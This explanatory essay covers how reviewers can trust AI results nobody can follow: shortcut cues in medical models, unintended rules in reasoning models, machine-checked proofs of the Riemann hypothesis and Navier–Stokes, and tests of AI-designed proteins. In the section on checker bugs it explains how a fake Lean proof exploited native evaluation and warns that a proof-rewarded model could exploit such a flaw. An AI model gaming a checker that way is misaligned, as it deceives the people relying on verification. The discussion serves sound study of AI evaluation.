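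Testing the model on another 10,000 X-rays from Hospital A would only measure its 95% accuracy there more precisely. Suppose a second model looks for cloudy patches in the lungs. At each hospital, it finds them in 160 of the 200 patients with pneumonia and in 80 of the 800 without, so it is right 88% of the time. Anyone who chose between the models by their accuracy at Hospital A would pick the first, which ignores the lungs.

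Hospital A could rely on the mark as long as its staff kept the same habits, but they would learn little from it because they already knew these patients were very ill. Some shortcuts have this problem in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that looks for the tube might do well on all their records and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

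### Testing a cue

Staff at Hospital A can expose the shortcut without any data from Hospital B. If they cover only the mark on each X-ray, the first model changes its answer on all 210 marked X-rays and the second model changes none. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test with the Ferrari. The edit itself might affect a model's answer, so DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swaps with random patches.

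This test requires a cue to check, and a highlighting method can suggest one. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network to make negative X-rays look positive and examined what it changed. The network altered the lungs, but also the markers and the edges of the image. Some cues are too widespread to cover up. In Zech's study, on average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

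Another way is to test the model where the correlation should break, such as in a hospital with different habits. This doesn't require knowing what the cue is. But a good result doesn't prove that the model uses real signs of disease, because some shortcuts also work in the new place. DeGrave and colleagues found that infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in the X-rays in both of their datasets. Age can work in the same way, since older patients were more likely to have the disease. Such a shortcut "is not wrong per se", DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), but doctors wouldn't expect it. A doctor who had already considered the patient's age would then count it twice.

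It is better to keep such cues out of the training data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. Researchers can also test the dataset for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each detect a particular kind, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. The programs detected both of these in a public COVID-19 dataset, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the programs cannot detect.

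A reviewer should also ask why the cue and the answer occur together. Often they share a cause. A barometer predicts storms because falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings bad weather. Moving the needle by hand would change the forecast but not the weather, yet the barometer is still useful. Editing a cue therefore shows whether a model depends on it, but not whether the cue is reliable. The portable scanner's mark and pneumonia also share a cause, since very ill patients are more likely to have pneumonia and staff bring the scanner to them. But that link depends on a hospital's habits, which can change much more easily than the physics of air pressure.

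### Patterns that people cannot see

A cue can predict the answer well even when no one knows why the two are correlated. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make a neural network mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations exploit real patterns in the data, which are highly predictive but fragile and incomprehensible to people. Many researchers had previously thought the mistakes came from networks learning random noise.

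To test this, the researchers altered pictures of dogs until a network classified them as cats, labelled them "cat", and did the same with other categories. The labels looked wrong to a person, but a network trained only on these pictures could recognise ordinary photographs of cats. When they instead removed the fragile patterns from the training pictures, the networks trained on them were harder to fool but less accurate.

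This is good evidence that the patterns are more than noise, but weaker evidence that they are safe to rely on, because the test photographs came from the same kind of collection as the training pictures. The tag on the horse pictures would have passed that test too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are linked to visible ones, as a scrap of fur texture might be, from those that are just artefacts of a dataset. The first kind should be more likely to keep working in new pictures.

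Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that predictive success can't show whether such a pattern is a real regularity that people can't perceive or have no concept for, or an artefact of how the network processes data. He compares such artefacts to lens flares in photographs. A flare doesn't correspond to any object in the scene, and someone who doesn't understand lenses might mistake it for one, but someone who does can use it to work out where the light came from. Buckner therefore wants a theory of the artefacts that neural networks produce, so that scientists can tell which patterns to study, which to correct for and which to use with care.

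He connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Any set of observations fits many rules that make different predictions about the next case. People usually choose the rule that uses familiar concepts, but a neural network may learn another, and past accuracy can't show which is better.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that whether people can follow a model matters less than how much outside evidence connects it to the thing it is about. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". A model that classifies skin cancers from photographs has little link uncertainty, because doctors have good evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, while a model meant to detect sexual orientation from faces has a great deal. Sullivan mainly asks whether a model can help people understand something, but the same evidence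 matters when they decide whether to rely on its answers, as it does for drugs that work in ways no one can explain.

AlphaFold does well by this standard, although no one knows which statistical associations it relies on. Biologists have long known that a protein's sequence of building blocks largely determines its shape. AlphaFold has also been tested in CASP, a regular contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

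However, evidence that a link exists doesn't show that a particular model uses it. Doctors have long known that pneumonia is visible on X-rays, yet the COVID-19 networks relied heavily on markers and image edges. A reviewer therefore needs both outside evidence for the link and a test of what the model responds to. AlphaFold's blind tests help with both, because a shortcut that worked only on known proteins would probably have failed on the new ones.

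### Shortcuts in reasoning models

Reasoning models can write down the rule they are supposedly using, which lets reviewers check the rule as well as the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to write down the rule. OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77.1% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers, compared with 73% for people, who saw them as pictures.

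In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, which was an arbitrary label, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 used a rule about which colours were rarest, and happened to get the right answer.

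When the models could also run code, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 19% of Claude's. For people, the figure was about 7%, but the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those were also unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be about 26%. That is unlikely, but the real gap could still be much smaller than it looks. People also had no colour numbers to exploit, and no one has tested how they would do with the numerical version.

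An unintended rule can still be a reasonable inference, because many rules fit when there are only a few examples. This is Goodman's problem on a small scale. The score alone can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it solved only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often found the right rule but misread the grid.

Testing a rule on more grids can show whether it generalises. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, solved 63.5% of the grids, but no model solved all ten grids for 24% or more of the puzzles. If Qwen had either applied the right rule to all of a puzzle's grids or failed on all of them, it would have solved all ten grids for about 63% of the puzzles. So it must often have solved some of a puzzle's grids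 and failed on others, as a model using a shortcut would. Careless errors would produce the same pattern, so a reviewer would have to check whether the failures occur where a particular shortcut stops working.

Mondorf and colleagues also found evidence of more general concepts inside the models. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had similar internal representations even when their rules were quite different. This shows that the models represent something the puzzles have in common, but it doesn't show that they use it to get the answer.

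A more direct test for the colour-number shortcut is to renumber the colours and ask again. A model that removes the top and bottom objects should produce the same grid in the new numbering, but one that breaks ties by colour number may remove different shapes. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments suggesting that models have also become too dependent on the standard numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the better-known puzzle sets that AI companies use to advertise their models' reasoning.

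## Can an answer be trusted when no one can follow its proof?

Until November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any complex number s with real part greater than 1 equals the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

A standard method extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the primes follow their average distribution about as closely as they could.

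On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

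Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The code has 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to read it all. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the files contained any comments to help a reader.

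A day later, the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" in it. The two organisations that coordinate this work, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the statement.

Specialists have been slower to respond to a proof that people can read. At almost the same time, the president of the American Mathematical Society published a 940-page manuscript, written without AI, in which Alessandro Masullo also claims to prove the hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad spent months examining it, but that many specialists were still withholding their opinion, partly because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed.

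### How a program checks a proof

A formal proof is written in a language with exact rules, so a program can check it without any information about its purpose. The following is a complete Lean proof that any whole number divisible by 4 is also divisible by 2. The symbol ∣ means "divides".

```
theorem two_divides (n : Nat) (h : 4 ∣ n) : 2 ∣ n :=
  have small : (2 : Nat) ∣ 4 := ⟨2, rfl⟩
  Nat.dvd_trans small h
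```

The top line is the theorem: for any natural number n, given a fact h that 4 divides n, it follows that 2 divides n. The checker works through the rest like this:

1. The middle line has to establish that 2 divides 4. By definition, this means that some number k satisfies 4 = 2 × k. The proof offers k = 2, and "rfl" (for reflexivity) tells the checker to compute both sides and compare them. Both are 4, so the checker records the fact under the name "small".
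2. The last line applies a theorem from Lean's library: if a divides b, and b divides c, then a divides c. Here "small" supplies "2 divides 4" and h supplies "4 divides n". The two 4s match, so the checker derives "2 divides n".
3. The checker compares this result with the claim in the top line. They are the same, so it accepts the proof.

If we change both 4s to 6 and nothing else, the checker rejects the proof, because 6 is not 2 × 2. But the new claim is still true, and setting k = 3 would fix the proof.

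Longer proofs normally leave out a lot of detail. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that a large program called the elaborator expands this shorthand into a minimal language. A small program called the kernel then checks the expanded proof step by step. If the elaborator makes a mistake that breaks the argument, the kernel should reject the result, so reviewers can trust the steps without trusting the elaborator.

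The kernel can be small because it can check each step without any information about where the argument is going. Checking the last line above required only the library theorem and two facts, and would have required nothing more if a million other lines had come before it. Once the kernel has checked a theorem, it can reuse the result without rechecking the proof. A longer proof therefore takes more time and memory, but no new rules. According to Xataka, a checker called nanoda finished checking the Riemann proof in 28 minutes by running 80 threads at once.

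A proof passes only if the checker accepts every line, and at this length even a very careful writer would probably make a mistake. If a writer averaged one mistake per million lines, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of writing 17.4 million lines without one would be about 1 in 36 million.

The number of lines is a poorer measure of how hard the argument is. Formal proofs have to build everything from basic rules, and Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from the usual axioms of set theory takes more than 26,000 steps. Mathlib exists so that people don't have to repeat such work. The Riemann proof needed much established theory that Mathlib lacked, and ITHome reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, while the rest builds the tools for it.

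### Bugs in the checker

Proof checkers are software, so they can have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits produced a Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that was only a few lines long. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and its real proof is enormous. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the code requested one byte of a text, starting at an astronomically distant position. By Lean's logical definition, the result is an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

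The fake proof relied on native evaluation, an optional shortcut that lets compiled code settle a calculation, and not on a flaw in the kernel. Lean records each use of this shortcut as an extra axiom, so anyone who listed the theorem's axioms would have seen it. Lean's developers finished fixing the problem within five days. However, Trail of Bits had found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and a model rewarded for producing accepted proofs could come across a similar one and exploit it.

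For this reason, the Riemann proof went through many checks on different machines. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes how a computer with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the file exactly. The checkers ran on this export, which contains no program that could interfere with them. The checkers included Lean's official kernel and others that different people had written in different programming languages, and all of them accepted the proof.

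Suppose three checkers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting this proof. If their bugs were unrelated, the chance of all three accepting it would be one in a billion. The real chance would be higher, because the programs follow the same rules and their writers might misread a rule in the same way. If the rules themselves allowed a contradiction, every correct checker would accept a false proof.

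Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, reduce this risk. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that each has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. A reviewer still has to assume that the computers ran the programs correctly and that set theory is sound, an assumption that nearly all of modern mathematics relies on.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is true of the proof's steps, but even a proof with no errors is useless if the theorem it proves is not the intended one.

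### What people still have to check

No kernel can tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib is short. In ordinary notation, it is:

If a complex number s satisfies ζ(s) = 0 and is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then its real part is ½.

A small change to the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could make a proof of it useless. If the statement covered only numbers with real part greater than 1, it would be easy to prove, because the zeta function has no zeros there. The proof checker Lean would accept that proof, but it would have no bearing on the actual hypothesis.

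The definitions the statement uses matter just as much. In Mathlib, an infinite sum that doesn't converge has the value 0 by convention. If someone defined the zeta function by its infinite sum for every s, ζ(0.3) would be 0, since the sum doesn't converge there. The real part of 0.3 is not ½, so Lean would accept a short disproof of the "Riemann hypothesis", even though the statement would look exactly the same as the correct one.

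Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the definitions that Mathlib uses. In the same project, they proved Dirichlet's theorem, a famous result about prime numbers in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. When known theorems follow from a definition, that is good evidence for it, because a wrong definition would probably have made some of them fail.

It also helps that the statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, so he and Claude had no chance to write a version that was easier to prove. When an AI system writes both the proof and the formal statement of an obscure problem, that protection is missing, and an expert has to read the statement and its definitions with more suspicion.

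Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any Lean proof. They are whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The table shows how reviewers can check for the main faults and what they found in this case.

| Possible fault | How to look for it | The Riemann proof |
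|---|---|---|
| The statement or a definition is wrong | Experts read them | Experts had vetted Mathlib's version |
| The code proves a different statement | Compare it with a separate file that uses only Mathlib | Two tools found an exact match |
| The proof assumes something extra or leaves a step unfinished | List its axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The checker has a bug | Run other checkers on the export | All accepted it |

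The third row matters because Lean has a command, "sorry", that lets people leave a step to prove later. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that one "sorry" in a minor lemma lets Lean accept everything that depends on that lemma. The list of axioms also shows whether a proof relies on "sorry".

Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which applies to a larger family of functions. The kernels checked those steps in the same way, but the communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Many theorems in number theory depend on the generalised version, and anyone who wants to use it needs separate assurance that its formal statement is the right one.

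Before the certificate came out, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was already "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. He said his one caution was making sure Lean had proved the intended thing, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented the checks, later put the chance of anything odd at roughly zero, according to Xataka.

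### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

OpenAI solved another famous problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can. The company released a Lean version of the proof and a 166-page paper that its AI had drafted.

Parts of the paper and the Lean code contain different arguments, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found when they compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Many readers would otherwise take the code as confirmation of the paper.

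They first show how this can happen with a simple example, proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a wrong proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to put that argument into Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

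The model found a better proof because it had to produce one that Lean would accept. A model that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it doesn't have to stick to the original argument. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't require this either.

One of the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an operation N, which takes a derivative in a fixed direction, and its inverse N⁻¹, which undoes it. Both versions bound the size of N⁻¹F for a smooth function F:

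Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K are constants that depend on m. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean code uses m + 5. The paper's claim is therefore stronger, and the Lean code doesn't prove it.

That doesn't make the paper wrong. We can break F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, each wave's size is at most about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by |k|ᵐ, and applying N⁻¹ multiplies it by at most about |k|, which leaves |k|⁻³. In two dimensions, a sum of |k|⁻ᵖ converges when p is greater than 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean code uses one more than it needs at this step.

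Another, more substantial difference is in the proof that a solution is unique. Part of the paper's proof bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean code proves a different bound by a different method, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two hard to compare. The Lean bound includes a quantity that the paper's bound doesn't need.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves it, and make no claim about whether the paper is correct. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the Navier–Stokes code had also passed checkers that people built themselves. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, both proofs could be correct.

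The paper's claim to have been checked is in doubt. A researcher who wants to reuse its pressure bound can't cite the Lean code as proof and has to check that part by hand. The code may still support the parts of the paper that it matches closely, if there are any, but someone has to show which parts those are.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, because the general problem is even harder than the halting problem. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. This limit applies to all possible texts, so checking a single paper may still be possible. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma on N⁻¹, it found the mismatch in less than four minutes. They then had to confirm it by hand, which they describe as delicate and time-consuming.

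### From four colours to stacked oranges

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needed five colours and took the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of a list of arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that any map containing one of these arrangements could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicted the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours. The list had well over a thousand arrangements, and nobody could check all the computer's work by hand.

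Referees had more trouble with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that also relied heavily on computers. According to Xataka, twelve referees for a leading journal spent four years on it and could say only that they were "99%" sure. Hales decided that a machine would have to settle the matter. In 2003 he announced a project to write a formal proof, and he completed it in 2014.

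By then Georges Gonthier had also produced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, in 2005. Its readers could trust a general proof checker that many people besides Gonthier had used and tested, whereas readers of the 1976 proof had to trust a program written just for that proof. Maynard was initially about as confident in the Riemann proof as the referees had been in Hales's, and the checks that followed took about a day instead of eleven years.

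### Is a proof still a proof if no one can survey it?

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in the *Journal of Philosophy* that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematical knowledge is. A traditional proof, he thought, is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that the conclusion follows. No one had done this for the computer's part of the Appel–Haken proof. Mathematicians believed that part because they accepted that a computer of a certain kind, running a certain program, would report success only if the arrangements had the required property, and that such a computer had reported success.

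That last claim is the report of an experiment, so it depends on physics and engineering, since the computer could have malfunctioned. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem must also accept that some mathematical knowledge is partly empirical. He did accept the theorem, so his argument was about the kind of knowledge it gives us.

Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon proves many results that others can follow, and later announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check. Other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. We have better evidence that computers are reliable, but it is still evidence about the source.

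Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. A proof needs steps that really lead to the conclusion. People surveyed proofs because they had no other way to check them, but that doesn't make surveyability part of being a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that calculations by hand have the same empirical element. Someone adding up a long column of figures relies on attention and memory, which can also fail.

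Ordinary mathematics supports their point. In 2019, Buzzard said that no human "alive or dead" knew all the details of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*. Mathematicians accepted the proof because senior experts did. Claude has since written it out in 13 million lines of Lean. The Riemann proof differs in that some parts may never have had a human reader, whereas at least one person had understood each part of the Fermat proof.

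In 1998, Tyler Burge distinguished what we need to *get* a belief from what *justifies* it. I need my eyes to read a proof in a book and memory to keep track of its earlier steps, but my reasons for accepting the theorem aren't facts about my eyes or memory. Burge argued that we may also accept an intelligible message from what appears to be a rational source, unless we have a reason not to. He thought this could apply to a computer's output, since the machine carries out reasoning that people designed. On this view, someone could know a theorem they learned from a computer without relying on empirical evidence to justify it.

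The weak point in Burge's account is the condition "unless we have a reason not to". Someone who has read about the fake proof of Fermat's theorem has such a reason, and would sensibly want to know which version of Lean was running and what axioms the proof used. Burge's account may fit a person who trusts a calculator for a single sum, but the people who checked the Riemann proof behaved more like Tymoczko's experimenters, repeating a procedure on many machines and comparing the results.

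But their experiment differed from the one in 1976 in a way that favours Teller. They had a complete proof in a file, and anyone could check any single step by hand, but nobody could check them all. The practical advice is the same whichever philosopher is right, because Tymoczko, Teller and Burge all thought that people could know a theorem this way. The wider question of whether reliability alone can justify belief also arises for systems without a proof checker.

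### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

For about eighteen months before the Riemann proof, interviewers asked mathematicians how they would feel about a Lean proof that no human could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers. Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count 20 billion tokens of unreadable Lean as a proof of the hypothesis *for him*. De Moura said such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, as long as several kernels agreed and someone had confirmed the statement. He expected researchers to divide the proof into pieces and study them one by one.

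They were not really disagreeing about whether the theorem would be true. Ellenberg wanted something a certificate can't provide. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich gave a similar answer, although he sits on an advisory board of the organisation that develops Lean. He does mathematics to understand it, and if an AI gave him an enormous proof, he would ask it how it had found the answer. He thinks proofs are necessary because intuition is often wrong, but he doesn't think checking an idea is the same as understanding it.

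For some purposes, knowing that a theorem is true is enough. The mathematician Ken Ono noted in the same interviews that hundreds or thousands of papers start by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Authors who need only the original hypothesis can now drop that assumption, even if they don't understand the proof. Similarly, an engineer can use a theorem to show that a program is correct without understanding how the theorem was proved.

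But many mathematicians wanted the proof for the ideas it would contain. Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that people prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics, or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. The 17.4 million lines may contain such an idea, but a certificate doesn't show where. Tao also warned in the earlier interviews that solving a problem doesn't always produce a clear explanation. His example was the four-colour theorem, which still has no conceptually clear proof.

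In a lecture that Superinteressante describes, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, having other mathematicians absorb it, and making it part of theory and teaching. AI and Lean have made the first two much faster. While finding a proof, a human author usually learns things that help with the last three stages, such as which approaches failed and which steps matter. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" around a proof, and a machine-written proof can lack it and still be entirely correct.

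The Navier–Stokes proof has so far given people little understanding. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Maynard said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but that for now it "doesn't teach us much". Both were speaking to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), and they believed the proof was correct.

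Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thinks it matters *why* nobody understands a proof. It may be badly explained, or too complicated for anyone to get through in a lifetime. A proof that complicated, he said, would make him more confident in something he already believed but wouldn't much change his life as a mathematician. If a proof were only badly explained, many people would set about reading it with AI's help. The Riemann proof may well be only badly explained, since a team at Anthropic soon rewrote it in about 76,000 lines of code, though no mathematician has yet read that version through.

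Conrad, who had examined Masullo's rival manuscript, called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that he didn't fully understand. There is a case for expecting authors to be able to explain their own work, but the objection gives little reason to doubt the theorem, because the checks never relied on Alpöge's understanding or Claude's. Lean had checked the code, but not the machine-written summary that Alpöge used to describe the parts Claude worked out. He included this description in a four-page note and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense".

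## What can a reviewer check when no formal proof is possible?

A proof checker can help only with a question that someone can state in a logical language. No one can do that for "Will this protein attach to that one?" or "Is this dismissal lawful in Colombia?" A reviewer who can't follow a machine's reasoning on such a question is much like a juror hearing two expert witnesses contradict each other. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how someone in that position can reasonably decide whom to believe.

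### A novice and two experts

Goldman's novice has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them, and so can't test the experts against what he or she already knows. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman disagreed. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether an eyewitness was there and has good eyesight, and there may be similar evidence about experts. He listed five possible sources:

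1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. ratings by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and licences
4. signs that an expert has an interest in one answer
5. the experts' track records

A novice can rarely check an expert's arguments directly, because only another expert can tell whether most of the statements in them are true. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. A quick, smooth reply is a much weaker sign, since coaching can produce it, and with language models it is hardly a sign. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models. Across 11,055 written answers, an automatic measure of how well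 an answer addressed its question had a correlation of only 0.08 with correctness.

Credentials such as exam scores can help a reviewer choose between models, but they don't show how often the chosen model will be right at work. On the multiple-choice questions, which resemble an exam, the best model scored 90.5%, and the models' ranking closely matched their ranking on written answers. But when a small legal team scored a sample of written answers from all 15 models, it found only 41.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer.

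To illustrate how interests can bias conclusions, Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Training can similarly push a model's answers towards whatever its graders approve of. The company that sells a model also often publishes the evidence that it works, so a reviewer should ask who ran the tests.

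Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there can check by looking up. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer that she knows something he doesn't, without learning any astronomy.

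A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that such methods reliably leave a novice with a better justified judgment. The doubt is weaker for a machine's track record, because a reviewer can test a model on 10,000 cases with known answers, which a juror can't do with a witness. It is stronger for agreement between machines, because anyone can run a thousand copies of a model, and all of them will tend to make the same mistakes.

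### Testing the answer itself

Sometimes a reviewer can set aside the question of expertise and test the answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described laboratory tests of minibinders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. GPT-6.2 proposed their shapes, and specialised biology models then helped supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to make.

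OpenAI's research partner, Onava, tested 322 candidate proteins designed by GPT-6.2. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, including 18 for IL-17A but only one for TrkA. The laboratory made the proteins and measured whether they attached, so it didn't have to follow GPT-6.2's reasoning.

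A system that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be very useful if testing is cheap. If each candidate has a 10.9% chance of binding, the chance that a batch of 20 contains at least one binder is

1 − 0.891²⁰ ≈ 0.90

When most candidates fail, however, the test's mistakes matter more. If the test wrongly showed binding for 1% of the roughly 290 proteins that don't bind, about three of the 35 hits would be false. This would make little difference to the 18 hits for IL-17A, but the single hit for TrkA might be one of the three, so it would be sensible to repeat the test before relying on that hit.

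A test result also applies only to the property measured. Kasanmascheff's news report *OpenAI* points out that a protein can bind to its target without changing the target's activity. To develop a drug, researchers would still have to find out how selectively the protein binds, how stable it is and what it does in the body.

The hit rate is harder to interpret as evidence about GPT-6.2. A stricter shortlist would raise it without any improvement in the designs. The rate also depends on the starting point. When GPT-6.2 redesigned parts of antibodies that already bound to their target, 128 of 182 redesigns (70%) still bound. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models are partly reproducing their training data. According to Infobae, OpenAI responds that the model wrote two sequences for the same new shape that differed at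 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding, but this evidence covers only one shape. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to know how the model will do on an unfamiliar target, though not to someone who just needs a binder.

OpenAI also ran cheaper tests in which software predicted whether a design would fold into the intended shape. An internal OpenAI model succeeded on 18.9% of 200 tasks by this measure, and Proteina, a specialised model, succeeded on 17.1%. These figures are only as reliable as the prediction software, which may be as hard to follow as the model it tests.

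### Having others work it out again

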